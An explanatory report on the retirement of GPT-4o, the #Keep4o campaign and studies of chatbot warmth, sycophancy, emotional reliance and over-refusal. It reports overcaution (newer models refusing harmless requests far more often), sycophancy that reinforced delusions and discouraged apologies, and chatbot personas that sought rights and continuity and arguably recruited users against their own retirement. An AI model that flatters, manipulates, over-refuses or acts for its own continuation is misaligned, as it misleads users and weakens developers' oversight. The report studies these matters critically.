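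The Code Orange goal can't have been mainly about GPT-4o's remaining users. By OpenAI's count, they made up 0.1% of users on a typical day in January, one-fiftieth of the 5% increase in daily users it wanted. They were already included in the daily count, so pleasing them would have done little to raise it. The 0.1% leaves out people who had already quit over the loss of GPT-4o, but there were probably too few of them to matter much, since Turley had said that usage rose after the August launch. To reach 5%, OpenAI had to appeal to a far larger group of people who found the default model dull or were trying competitors.

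OpenAI probably learned from the campaign, early and in detail, what GPT-5 lacked, and competition gave it a reason to act. It would probably have made GPT-5.1 warmer even without the petitions, but it might have done so more slowly and been less sure that people were missing warmth. A direct influence could mean anything from new training data to a manager having read the complaints.

### Training against emotional reliance

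OpenAI was making ChatGPT warmer while trying to stop it from encouraging dependence. In October 2025 the company classed emotional reliance as a safety risk and trained GPT-5 to discourage exclusive attachment to ChatGPT. Clinicians helped define what counts as unhealthy reliance, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Flags Emotional Reliance On ChatGPT As A Safety Risk*.

OpenAI built two new tests to measure progress. One checks whether a model's replies comply with OpenAI's policy on "unhealthy emotional dependence or attachment to ChatGPT". The other covers users who show signs of delusions, psychosis or mania. A language model grades the replies, and the score is the share that comply. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the emotional reliance score rose from 0.507 for the friendlier August version of GPT-5 to 0.976 for the October update, and the mental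 health score rose from 0.273 to 0.926.

OpenAI built the tests from difficult cases that its existing models had handled badly, so these figures don't mean that half of ordinary emotional conversations went wrong in August. Testing a new model on an old model's failures also tends to exaggerate progress. OpenAI's other evidence shows a smaller improvement. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* reported that outside experts reviewed more than 1,800 answers and found 39% to 52% fewer problematic ones from GPT-5 than from GPT-4o.

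GPT-5.1 then brought the two aims into conflict. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) gives these scores:

| Test | GPT-5 Instant, August | GPT-5 Instant, October | GPT-5.1 Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance | 0.688 | 0.986 | 0.945 |
| Mental health | 0.251 | 0.944 | 0.883 |

OpenAI called the declines slight, but they look larger when measured by failures. The share of replies that broke the policy on emotional reliance rose from 1.4% to 5.5%, and the share for mental health doubled to 11.7%. Scores are comparable only within one table, because the August version's score for emotional reliance rose from 0.507 to 0.688 between the two reports even though the model was the same.

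OpenAI also ran A/B tests to measure how often GPT-5.1 gave real users undesired replies. The Instant model again looked slightly worse than the October model on emotional reliance and slightly better on mental health, but undesired replies were too rare for either result to be reliable. GPT-5.1 Thinking, the slower model, clearly improved on emotional reliance in these tests, even though OpenAI had also made its default tone warmer, so warmth alone doesn't explain the Instant model's decline. OpenAI released both models and promised to investigate, so it didn't treat the previous score as a minimum for the next model.

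A month later OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 did better than GPT-5.1 on mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, according to Mashable's *OpenAI says new model GPT-5.2 is safer for mental health* (2025).

The tests have since become harder. In the original ones, the model usually continued a long conversation in which an older model had already behaved badly, and OpenAI graded only the final reply. By August 2026, it was also using simulated users who reacted to each answer and tried to draw the model into breaking the rules. It graded every reply in these conversations:

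| Model | Emotional reliance score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 0.987 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, at launch | 0.965 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, May update | 0.988 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | 0.989 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, for subscribers | 0.961 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, for free users | 0.965 |

OpenAI found no statistically significant difference in emotional reliance between GPT-5.6 Sol and the June version of GPT-5.5, so the table shows no clear trend. Small differences in these scores could matter in long conversations. If each GPT-5.6 Sol reply had an independent 3.9% chance of breaking the policy, about 55% of 20-reply conversations would contain at least one violation. The figure would be about 20% at the June model's rate of 1.1%. Real failures probably cluster in particular conversations, which would make both figures lower, and few users push as hard as the simulated ones. OpenAI saw no increase in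 undesirable replies when it tried GPT-5.6 with real users.

OpenAI has published less about sycophancy. It gave figures when it launched GPT-5, but the system cards for GPT-5.1 and the August version of GPT-5.6 contain no separate sycophancy score. It is therefore hard to check whether the friendlier defaults brought back some of the flattery. The tests for emotional reliance can miss flattery, because a model can praise a terrible business plan without encouraging the user to depend on it emotionally.

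On 27 October 2025, OpenAI also added a section called "Respect real-world ties" to the Model Spec. It discourages language or behaviour that could add to a person's isolation or emotional reliance, even if that person sees ChatGPT as a companion. The section has "root" authority, the highest level, so neither users nor developers can override it. An adult can choose the Friendly style and turn warmth up to "More", but the model is still not supposed to encourage them to withdraw from other people.

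OpenAI set stricter rules for how its models treat teenagers. It added principles for users under 18 to the Model Spec in December 2025, and clarified in August 2026 what kinds of relationship a chatbot may have with them. It trained GPT-5.6 to avoid romantic roleplay with teenagers and not to present itself as a substitute for real-world relationships.

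## Did the later models behave like GPT-4o?

In outside tests, GPT-4o's successors expressed about as much empathy as GPT-4o, flattered users less and were better at noticing when someone was in danger. They also used far fewer exclamation marks, produced less original writing and, by early 2026, refused harmless questions more often. These results give some support to the complaint that the later models were cold, but the difference was more in their style than in whether they acknowledged people's feelings.

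### Empathy in 210 scripted conversations

In *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) set out to measure the loss that #Keep4o users described, and expected GPT-4o to score highest for empathy. They tested three models through the API: the August 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o; GPT-5-mini, a small version of GPT-5; and o4-mini, a reasoning model included because of a configuration error.

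A clinical psychologist scripted the user's side of 14 conversations, eight about mental health and six with an AI companion. In one, a lonely retiree comes to depend on the chatbot. In each ten-message script, the person describes a problem, presses for advice, becomes more dependent or distressed, and raises a new worry before the conversation settles. Keeman and Keeman ran every script five times with each model, for a total of 210 conversations and 2,100 replies. A language model then scored each reply from 1 to 10 on six measures, taking the earlier messages into account.

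| Measure | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini | Statistically significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 | No |
| Recognizing a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 | Yes |
| Safety of advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 | Yes |
| Reliability | 8.93 | 8.77 | 8.67 | Yes |
| Consistency | 9.70 | 9.66 | 9.66 | No |
| Boundaries between person and AI | 9.91 | 9.83 | 9.89 | No |

The gaps were much larger at certain points in the conversations. When a 17-year-old with a history of self-harm began to describe their distress, GPT-4o's crisis score fell to 3.6, and in two of the five runs it missed the crisis entirely in those early messages. GPT-5-mini never scored below 7.8 in that conversation. With the lonely retiree, GPT-4o's score fell from 10 to 4.0 by its eighth reply, when GPT-5-mini's was still 9.87. But GPT-4o gave safer advice about panic attacks, scoring 9.68 against 7.64,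 and was better at resisting a user who tried to guilt-trip it into giving unsafe medical advice. Each of these comparisons is based on only five conversations per model.

The empathy result is precise enough to rule out a large loss on this scale. GPT-5-mini's average was 0.10 points higher than GPT-4o's. With 70 conversations per model and standard deviations of 0.73 and 0.63, the margin of error is roughly

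1.96 × √(0.73²/70 + 0.63²/70) ≈ 0.23

If GPT-4o had an advantage in these conversations, it was therefore probably no more than 0.13 points out of 10.

The scale may not capture what people missed. Keeman and Keeman gave every model the same instructions, which included "Be warm, helpful, and honest about your limitations." They regarded this as the models' default behaviour, but users complained about how the successors sounded when nobody had told them to be warm. The choice of models is also a problem, because the August 2024 snapshot is older than the versions of GPT-4o that people were using in 2025, and subscribers who lost GPT-4o in February 2026 moved to GPT-5.2, not GPT-5-mini.

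No clinician checked the scores against their own judgment, and the scoring software, EmpathyC, belongs to a company that Michael Keeman founded. All three models also averaged close to 9 for empathy, which makes it hard to tell a good reply from an exceptional one.

Keeman and Keeman suggest that users loved GPT-4o because it was less predictable, and people remember the best moments of an experience better than the average ones. GPT-4o's empathy scores varied slightly more than GPT-5-mini's, but they averaged 8.73 out of 10, so the extra variation could easily have come from weak conversations rather than brilliant ones. The scores of o4-mini varied even more, yet it had no such following. Keeman and Keeman attribute this to how few people chatted with it, which is possible but hard to test.

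The study is good evidence that newer models could still recognize and respond to feelings, but only weak evidence against the simpler claim that they sounded colder in ChatGPT. OpenAI itself had accepted that claim about GPT-5 eight days after the launch.

### GPT-4o and GPT-5 inside the app

Most researchers test chatbots through the API because it is easy to automate. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o and GPT-5 through both the API and the ChatGPT app. Another language model, Kimi K2, played a user drifting into conspiracy theories, mania or pseudoscience. For the app tests, research assistants copied Kimi K2's messages into ChatGPT and the replies back by hand for 20 turns.

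The team ran 56 conversations. Two people graded every reply for four harmful behaviours (sycophancy, escalation, reinforcing delusions and harmful advice) and four helpful ones, such as pushing back or suggesting outside help. They also rated how strong each behaviour was.

In the app, GPT-4o scored about three times as high as GPT-5 for harmful behaviour. In a conversation about a vaccine conspiracy, GPT-4o offered to draft a fictional whistleblower's memo about tampered vials, and then a fake internal response denying everything. GPT-5 still flattered the user nearly once per reply. The two models suggested outside help about equally often, but GPT-4o did so mostly near the start of a conversation, while GPT-5 did so more as the conversation went on, when the user was likely to need it more.

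GPT-4o behaved much worse through the API than in the app. Its score for harmful behaviour was nearly twice as high, and it suggested outside help only one-fortieth as often. Safety routing, which sends emotional messages in ChatGPT to other models, may explain part of this gap. It had begun shortly before the API tests in early October 2025. If the app tests took place at about the same time, some of the replies graded as GPT-4o's may have come from GPT-5. The difference between the two models would then be larger than the one measured in the app.

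GPT-5 also changed while keeping its name. In August, the API version that was meant to match ChatGPT showed roughly ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful behaviour. Kirgis and colleagues found that by October it showed more helpful behaviour than harmful. OpenAI's safety update of 3 October is a likely cause. Comparisons between GPT-4o and GPT-5 therefore depend on when GPT-5 was tested.

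The two graders agreed only moderately about individual replies, although the main results were the same with either grader. A larger limitation for #Keep4o is that all the conversations involved delusions, conspiracies or pseudoscience, so they don't show how either model treated someone who wanted company after work or help with a novel.

Evidence about the models of 2026 is less direct. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) tested 102 models, including GPT-5.6, on 60 opening messages from users who were leaning towards one side of a decision. It measured how far each model supported that leaning and found no trend towards more sycophancy over time. About three-quarters of the models were less sycophantic than the baseline, but the baseline was an average of GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, so it doesn't show which of those two agreed with users more.

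### What the psychiatrists found

In October 2025, Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that rates media for families, worked with psychiatrists at Stanford University to compare GPT-5 with GPT-4o. Nina Vasan, who directs the Stanford lab, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems. It gave advice suited to a particular condition, such as depression or an eating disorder, instead of just recommending a crisis hotline. But it could not detect harmful patterns over a long conversation.

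Vasan gave no scores, so the size of the improvement is unclear. Common Sense Media (2025) rated ChatGPT "High Risk" for teenagers that month and found that its safeguards had improved but still weakened in long conversations. The following month, Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025) covered GPT-5 and three competitors' chatbots but not GPT-4o.

The MIT lab that had worked with OpenAI on emotional use also found GPT-5 much improved in simulated crises. The model did less well when people described feeling addicted to chatbots, although it was meant to discourage dependence.

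Vasan praised the specific advice as "truly beautifully done". Keeman and Keeman took points off when a model's advice strayed into areas better left to professionals, so the two teams might disagree about whether the same reply was an improvement. Keeman and Keeman's lower advice score for GPT-5-mini does not necessarily mean that the model gave bad advice.

Other tests suggest that GPT-5 was too willing to answer in some cases. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, got harmful content from GPT-5 in 63 of 120 replies and found it more dangerous than GPT-4o, Futurism reported. For example, GPT-5 agreed to write a fictional suicide note addressed to parents, which GPT-4o refused to do.

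*Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) compares GPT-5 with GPT-4.1, another model that OpenAI has since retired from ChatGPT. GPT-5 scored 2.44 points lower for restraint in giving advice, but only 0.21 points lower for reflecting people's emotions accurately. Keeman and Keeman similarly found that empathy hardly changed while caution about advice declined. GPT-5.4 later recovered most of the lost restraint.

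By 2026, testers were complaining that ChatGPT was too friendly with teenagers. Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* describes more than 4,000 prompts that testers sent between July and September, before and after OpenAI introduced a mode for teenagers. ChatGPT still talked like a friend when teenagers treated it like a person, yet in the new mode it missed more than one in four of the crisis referrals that psychiatrists had judged necessary.

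### The campaign's figures on refusals

The #keep4o campaign's *EU / EEA Consumer Complaint Guide* (2026) gives subscribers a template email to OpenAI stating that refusals of harmless requests rose from 4.0% with GPT-4o to 17.7% with GPT-5.2. It attributes the figures to independent testing in 2,310 controlled trials.

*When Better Means Less* (2026), a preprint, appeared four days before OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. It compared the chat versions of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 with chatgpt-4o-latest, the API name for whichever version of GPT-4o ChatGPT was using. The comparison used ordinary benchmark questions, tests of sycophancy and empathy, hostile messages, nine longer conversations, and 60 questions designed to detect unnecessary refusals.

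The guide quotes the two percentages correctly but overstates the evidence behind them. The figure of 2,310 covers all the replies in the study, but only 527 counted towards the refusal rates. If those were divided evenly among the three models, GPT-4o refused about 7 times in 176 replies and GPT-5.2 about 31 times. Each model also seems to have answered each question about three times. A question that triggers one refusal will probably trigger another, so the 527 replies are not independent.

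The independence of the research is also debatable, though that doesn't make the measurement wrong. The code for *When Better Means Less* appears on GitHub under the campaign's own keep4o tag, and the preprint's entry lists Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, as an affiliation without explaining the connection.

The size of the increase depends on what counts as a refusal. Automatic scoring gave the rates of 4.0% and 17.7%, a rise by a factor of 4.4. Five language models from four providers also judged the replies, with borderline refusals included, and put the rates at 15.2% and 42.8%, a rise by a factor of 2.8. The increase matches what GPT-4o's users had been saying about excessive caution since the autumn.

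This does not necessarily contradict the tests in which GPT-5 was too willing to answer. Those tests covered GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, whereas GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 came after the October safety update. A model can also be both too willing to answer dangerous requests and too cautious about harmless ones if it judges a message more by alarming words than by its meaning.

The figures soon went out of date. The study's replies date from 2 February, and OpenAI updated GPT-5.2 Instant in both the app and the API eight days later. People who lost GPT-4o on 13 February got a version the study had not covered. By the time the campaign published its guide in March, OpenAI was replacing GPT-5.2 with GPT-5.3, which it had promised would refuse less often.

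Some of the study's other results may be closer to what campaigners felt. The share of replies with fully original creative content fell from 34.3% to 5.1%, and exclamation marks became up to 33 times rarer, though the newer chat models were better at staying engaged over several turns and keeping track of context. A judge scoring whether a reply acknowledges someone's grief could give the same score with or without an exclamation mark, but someone who had talked to GPT-4o every evening for a year would probably notice the difference and might well call it coldness.

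### Can a model be warm without being sycophantic?

A single reply can be both honest and sympathetic. If someone believes that the earth is flat and has just been humiliated for it, a chatbot can tell them that the earth is round and still be kind about the humiliation. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to argue that tests should score honesty and sympathy separately. It objects that ELEPHANT, an earlier benchmark, can count warranted sympathy as sycophancy, so a model could improve its score just by becoming colder.

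Making a model reliably both warm and accurate is harder. The clearest evidence is an experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, in which models trained on warmer rewrites of ordinary answers made more mistakes.

An earlier version of the paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), includes the instructions for rewriting the training examples. They called for caring language, sincere reassurance, an inclusive "we" and the tone of someone speaking to a trusted friend. They also banned emojis and required every factual detail to stay the same. The models became less accurate even though the rewritten examples were supposed to be as accurate as the originals.

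One plausible explanation is that people often comfort each other by agreeing, so a model trained on human writing associates comfort with agreement. The rewrites may also have softened some corrections despite the instructions. If either explanation is right, developers could try to weaken the link by training models on replies that both comfort and correct a person. But Pulipaka and colleagues note that no training method has yet been shown to cure sycophancy, and that even carefully filtered data can produce it.

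In their own test, a simulated user sent five messages in each conversation, reacting to the chatbot's replies and pressing for the answer it wanted. A language model then gave each conversation two scores. The first measured whether the chatbot kept to the evidence and kept its praise in proportion. The second measured whether it acknowledged what the user had shared, without exaggerating their feelings or overriding their choices. A chatbot could lose points for sycophancy if it refused to change its mind when the user gave good evidence against something it had agreed with earlier.

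The team tested eight widely used models. The models tended to give in to the user under sustained pressure and became cold when told to prioritize accuracy. This looks like the reverse of the warmth experiment, in which added warmth reduced accuracy.

The trade-off may be avoidable. The team deliberately chose hard scenarios, preferring those on which another model had already failed, so ordinary conversations should go better. Telling a finished model to put accuracy first is also cruder than training it to combine accuracy with sympathy. For now, though, a developer who makes a chatbot warmer can't assume it will stay equally honest, and has to test both.

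More warmth may not make a model better company. In *CompanionBench* (2026), a benchmark for emotional companionship, the most common failure was substituting warmth for substance. *CompanionBench* attributes this to a loop in which developers train models on preferences for warmth, then evaluate them with a single score that also rewards warmth.

### Which GPT-4o, and for how long?

These studies can settle some general questions about the models, such as whether GPT-5 reinforced delusions less than GPT-4o did. They are much less useful for judging whether a particular person lost something the newer models could not provide.

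It is hard to find the right version of GPT-4o to test. In Kirgis and colleagues' test, even chatgpt-4o-latest behaved very differently from the app. Since OpenAI closed that model, anyone starting a comparison has had to use an older snapshot or conversations saved earlier.

A dated snapshot may be less stable than OpenAI's description suggests. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) describes an experiment that used the August 2024 snapshot as an evaluator. A strong effect in May 2026 had disappeared by June. After checking that the procedure and the model's name were the same, the researchers concluded that OpenAI must have changed the model without announcing it. However, the effect was exactly zero in all eight June runs, which could also point to a fault in the test.

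The tests also used short conversations of one to 20 turns, and Kirgis and colleagues used temporary chats, which kept ChatGPT's memory out of the results. Many attached users had talked to GPT-4o for months, often with memory on. *CompanionBench* acknowledges that single-session tests, including its own, can't properly measure deep trust.

These tests also don't measure whether a new model keeps a persona that users already know. One #Keep4o user wrote that a companion called Rui was not Rui without GPT-4o. A new model could score 9 out of 10 for empathy and still not seem like Rui to that user.

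Researchers could test this by asking volunteers to share their old conversations and having GPT-4o and a newer model each continue them. Volunteers would then say which continuation sounded like their companion, without being told which model wrote it. If they could not tell, the loss would come more from knowing that the model had changed than from how it behaved. Researchers would have to run the test before the last snapshots close in January 2027.

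## Should user attachment count as evidence of what a model ought to be like?

Attachment is good evidence that a model matters to someone and that taking it away will hurt them. It is much weaker evidence that the model is good for that person, or that OpenAI should make later models resemble it. Some critics even argue that the loyalty of GPT-4o's users was a symptom of the model's flaws.

### The argument that GPT-4o recruited its defenders

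The OpenAI employee "roon", who hoped in November 2025 that GPT-4o would die soon, called the model "insufficiently aligned". Wu confirmed roon's job from a public letter whose signatories had to prove where they worked. The post gave no reasons, but it fits an argument that other critics of GPT-4o have spelled out:

1. Training rewards replies that users approve of.
2. A model that is good at winning approval makes some users attached to it.
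3. Attached users defend the model when its developer tries to remove it.
4. Traits that win defenders are therefore more likely to survive, in that model or its successors.

People may try to keep a model they like even if the model wants nothing, just as farmers replant the apples that people like to eat. Keeman and Keeman cite a researcher who argued that if a model optimized for emotional attunement can lead people to oppose its retirement, the attachment is itself a safety concern.

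Campaigners took roon's remark very differently. According to the Chinese version of the #keep4o movement's February 2026 press release, *#keep4o 社群新聞稿 敬請轉發*, roon was responding to a user in obvious distress. The campaigners concluded that OpenAI wanted to eliminate human connection instead of aligning its models with human needs. For them, a model is aligned if it serves the person talking to it. Roon was presumably judging alignment by the developers' intentions, which can include serving people in ways they don't immediately enjoy.

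The best-known version of the argument comes from Adele Lopez, in *The Rise of Parasitic AI*. Lopez searched Reddit by hand and recorded 115 cases in which a chatbot persona had come to dominate what someone posted. Typically, the user believed they had "awakened" the persona, then published its manifestos, campaigned for AI rights and shared prompts that produced similar personas in other people's chatbots. The vast majority of these cases began with GPT-4o, and they became common just after the 27 March 2025 update, the version employees called GG.

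Lopez called a persona parasitic only if it spread itself and harmed the user, and thought most of the personas met this definition, mainly because they reinforced false beliefs. Lopez pointed out that parasites in nature usually intend no harm, and thought the personas' behaviour had probably emerged without malice too. When GPT-4o returned in August 2025, Lopez at first assumed the model had been lucky to inspire a successful campaign, but later became less sure that it was luck.

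A follow-up essay, *Persona Parasitology*, separates a persona's apparent intentions from the reasons it spreads. On this view, a persona can express a sincere wish for peaceful friendship and still belong to a pattern of text that spreads by capturing people's time, so a chatbot's kindness does not show that it is harmless. *The alignment problem is upstream of the model* makes a much stronger claim, attributing a purpose to the model as well as an effect. It says GPT-4o created a mystical religion "to propagate itself through human hosts".

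### How well the argument fits what happened

The claim that OpenAI trained on approval is well supported, although critics sometimes simplify it. For example, *OpenAI's myopia just keeps causing alignment problems* traces GPT-4o's sycophancy to the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons but leaves out the earlier training on side-by-side choices that insiders described.

It is harder to show that winning approval creates attachment, because OpenAI has not published an experiment on this with GPT-4o. The closest evidence is a trial in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) that varied how strongly another model sought a relationship with its users. A moderate setting was the most engaging and produced the most attachment. A developer who trained a model only for approval could therefore bring attachment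 close to its peak without intending to.

Users attached to GPT-4o did defend it, but that doesn't mean the model steered them into it. Many campaigners also had practical reasons or objected to how OpenAI had treated them. Lai compares #Keep4o with #DeleteFacebook and Reddit's blackouts, and draws on the economist Albert Hirschman's distinction between "exit" and "voice". When leaving a service is hard and the company decides alone, people tend to stay and protest. Facebook and Reddit users were angry about things like feeds and data practices, without a chatbot having talked to them or flattered them.

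GPT-4o's users also had a grievance that did not require affection for the model. The #keep4o movement reports that Altman told viewers of a livestream on 29 October 2025 that OpenAI had no plans to retire GPT-4o. In the same broadcast, he answered "yes" when a user asked whether adults would get the older models back without rerouting. Users lost GPT-4o three and a half months later.

To show that GPT-4o recruited its defenders, researchers would need conversations in which the model encouraged people to campaign before they had thought of it. Lai and Wu studied only public posts, so their work can't show this. Lopez's cases are closer, since the personas' messages included requests for rights and continuity. But Lopez estimated only thousands or tens of thousands of such cases, while several hundred thousand people may have chosen GPT-4o on a typical day in January 2026. Lopez also gave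 no figure for how many of these users joined #Keep4o.

Readers of the essay disputed the word "parasitic". One suggested that people who believed a chatbot was sentient might simply be misguided altruists trying to help it. Another asked what data supported the claim that most cases were harmful. Lopez replied that a parasite is still a parasite if its host consents, and that the chatbots had inflated people's sense of their own importance. The question about data remains a serious problem, because Lopez judged harm from what people posted and did not examine the people themselves or follow a comparison group.

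The claim that traits survive when users defend them fits the campaign of August 2025, but not the louder one that failed in February 2026. A supporter of the claim could reply that it concerns the traits rather than the model, and OpenAI did make its later default models warmer. But it also trained them to discourage emotional reliance, and in outside tests they flattered users less. OpenAI kept some of what users had liked and worked against what might have made them dependent. This is much more like a developer choosing which traits to keep than like traits spreading through users' attachment to them.

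Several commenters on *Persona Parasitology* objected to its use of biology. Evolution by natural selection needs copies with small variations that compete, whereas a company copies a model's weights exactly and changes its behaviour through training. One reader answered that popular models still bring in money, which companies use to build similar ones. That is true, but people at those companies decide what to build, and they can choose to build something different.

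The same discussion offers some evidence that the personas depended on GPT-4o. A Reddit moderator estimated that posts of this kind had fallen to between a third and a half of their earlier level, and someone who had tracked individual cases found only about half still active in December 2025. Another commenter thought that new cases had mostly stopped appearing once GPT-4o was gone. These are impressions without published counts, but a pattern that spread itself effectively should have declined less after the loss of one model.

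A modest version of the argument survives all this. Training on approval can create attachment, and attachment gives a company a reason to keep whatever caused it. Even this version weakens a campaign as evidence. Suppose that before any protest, you think it equally likely that a model is good or bad for its devoted users. If a good model has a 90% chance of inspiring a campaign like #Keep4o and a bad one has a 10% chance, then

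P(good, given a campaign) = 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1) = 90%

Now suppose that the developer trained the model to win approval, so that even a bad model has a 60% chance of inspiring a campaign. Given the same protest, the probability that the model is good is then 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6), or 60%. The numbers are invented, but they show why people's devotion to a product is weaker evidence that it is good if its maker trained it to please them. How much weaker depends on how much pleasing people differs from helping them, which experiments can measure.

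### People trust the chatbot that takes their side

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examined what happens when a chatbot sides with someone in a quarrel. The researchers first gave 11 models, including GPT-4o, thousands of accounts of things people had done or were considering. The models endorsed those actions 49% more often than humans did. On 2,000 Reddit posts where other users had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

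The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of those disputes and read a single reply. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with GPT-4o over eight rounds. According to Cheng, Lee and colleagues' preprint of the same title (2025), one version of the chatbot in these live chats had hidden instructions to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other had instructions to treat them as the opposite.

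The table compares people who got the approving version with people who got the disapproving one. The figures for imagined disputes come from the first of the two experiments, which had 804 participants.

| Measure | Imagined dispute | Real dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −10% |
| Rated quality of the reply | +9% | +9% |
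| Trust in the model's ability | +6% | +8% |
| Trust in the model's integrity | +6% | +9% |
| Willingness to use it again | +13% | +13% |

People gave higher ratings to the approving chatbot, which made them less willing to apologize than the disapproving one did. They also had trouble recognizing flattery, and described both chatbots as "objective" or "fair" about equally often. If people can't tell that a chatbot is flattering them, they can't correct for it in their ratings. Participants trusted a reply less when they were told it came from an AI than when they thought a person had written it, but the reply influenced them just as much.

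The result for tone is more encouraging for GPT-4o's supporters. Cheng and colleagues wrote some replies in a warm, human style and others in a neutral, machine-like one. Tone had no detectable effect on whether people thought they were in the right or wanted to make amends. The harm came from the agreement, so in principle a developer could give people the warmth they miss without the agreement, although Ibrahim and colleagues' results with warmer models suggest this is hard in practice.

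The experiments had no neutral chatbot, because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. Participants may have preferred the approving version partly because they disliked being scolded. In the real disputes, nobody had established who was at fault, so some participants may have been right to feel justified. The imagined disputes, where readers had already blamed the person, are better evidence that flattery distorts judgment. Everyone had at most one conversation, so these results concern first impressions, whereas many people had used GPT-4o for months.

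### Enjoying a chatbot less and missing it more

Kirk and colleagues followed people for long enough to see attachment begin. They recruited 2,028 British adults, chosen to match the census, to talk to the open model Llama 3.1 70B for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers made five versions of the model with a steering vector, a list of numbers that they added to its internal state while it wrote:

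new state = old state + λ × steering vector

At λ = 1, the chatbot joked, expressed feelings, claimed experiences of its own and showed an interest in the relationship. At λ = −1 it was formal and distant, and at 0 it behaved as usual. For each person, the team randomly chose the version, the topic (personal matters or British politics) and whether the chatbot could remember earlier conversations.

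Averaged over the month, the versions that sought a relationship differed from those that avoided one as follows, on scales from 0 to 100:

| Measure | Difference in points |
|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.4 |
| Likeable | +5.4 |
| Helpful | +0.2 (not significant) |
| User felt understood | +10.3 |
| User felt sad when conversations ended | +6.0 |
| User planned to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
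| User saw the AI as a friend more than a tool | +14.5 |

In the first conversation, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the distant ones, but by the twentieth the gap was only 4 points. People also felt sadder about conversations ending as the weeks passed, and this sadness increased faster with the relationship-seeking versions.

Psychologists call the pleasure of an experience "liking" and the urge to repeat it "wanting". The two usually go together, but in addiction people can want something more while enjoying it less. Kirk and colleagues saw signs of this in 23% of participants, who became sadder about conversations ending even as they liked the chatbot less. This pattern was roughly 4 percentage points more common among people who used a relationship-seeking version than among those who used a distant one. The increase was about 9 points when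 the conversations were also about personal matters.

The researchers also found that people felt less understood each week, which wouldn't be expected in a deepening friendship. This counts against a more innocent explanation they considered, that the excitement wore off while the attachment grew, as happens in long friendships. A month with a relationship-seeking chatbot also didn't improve people's emotional or social health compared with a month with a distant one. The estimated effect on emotional health was zero, and precise enough to rule out all but a very small average benefit or harm.

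The trial is the best available evidence that people can like a model without benefiting from it, but it doesn't show that a quarter of users are becoming addicted. The researchers sorted every participant into one of four patterns, so the 23% describes how people's feelings changed and isn't a diagnosis. The changes were also small. Ratings of how engaging the relationship-seeking versions were fell by only about 3 points over the month, and the rest of the gap closed because participants warmed to the distant versions. Some ChatGPT users who found GPT-5 cold in its first week might have come to like it too, although they had just lost a warmer model and the trial's participants had not.

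Most of the increase in sadness came in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access to the chatbot. The threat of loss seems to have brought out feelings that were weaker or less noticeable before. #Keep4o campaigners wrote many of their posts under the same kind of threat, so those posts are better evidence of what losing GPT-4o felt like than of what using it had been like. The trial also can't show what happened to people who sought out GPT-4o because something else in their lives was missing, because the researchers assigned the chatbots.

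### Choice, welfare and the pain of removal

Many campaigners believed that adults should choose their own tools, and that OpenAI should not decide which friendships were good for them. One of Lopez's readers made the same case for people who want to speak up for AI personas. Lopez partly agreed, and didn't object to people being friends with an AI. We let adults enjoy novels and football without evidence that these improve anyone's score on a wellbeing questionnaire. People also know things about their own lives that no trial measures, such as whether a chatbot helped them start writing again after an injury.

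One objection is that the product helps to create the preference. People in Kirk's trial became more interested in AI companionship because a researcher had assigned them a friendlier chatbot. But all tastes have causes, and we don't normally dismiss a love of music because a parent encouraged it. The objection is strongest when people would reject the influence if they could see it, or already want to stop using the product. Altman made a similar distinction in an August 2025 post, reproduced in *Bluesky Thread* (2025), writing that it was bad if someone "wants to use ChatGPT less and feels like they cannot".

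A user's choice of chatbot also affects people who had no say in it. If a chatbot persuades someone that they don't owe an apology, for example, a friend or relative goes without one. And an adult's right to use GPT-4o doesn't include a right to make ChatGPT's default model behave like it for hundreds of millions of other users.

Cheng and colleagues want developers to train for people's long-term interests instead of momentary approval. They doubt that companies will do this voluntarily, because flattery brings users back, and suggest that regulators could require sycophancy tests before a model is released. GPT-4o is a good argument for their view. In Keeman and Keeman's tests, it scored highly for empathy but sometimes missed early signs that a teenager was in danger, and someone who feels understood can't easily notice what the chatbot missed.

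But somebody has to decide what is good for users in the long term, and OpenAI has a conflict of interest. It saves money by retiring old models and is defending lawsuits over GPT-4o, and it could describe almost any unpopular change as being for users' own good. Average results can't settle individual cases either, because a trial that finds no overall benefit may include some people whom the chatbot helped a great deal and others whom it harmed. A company that overrides what its users say they want should at least publish the measure it used, so that they can dispute it.

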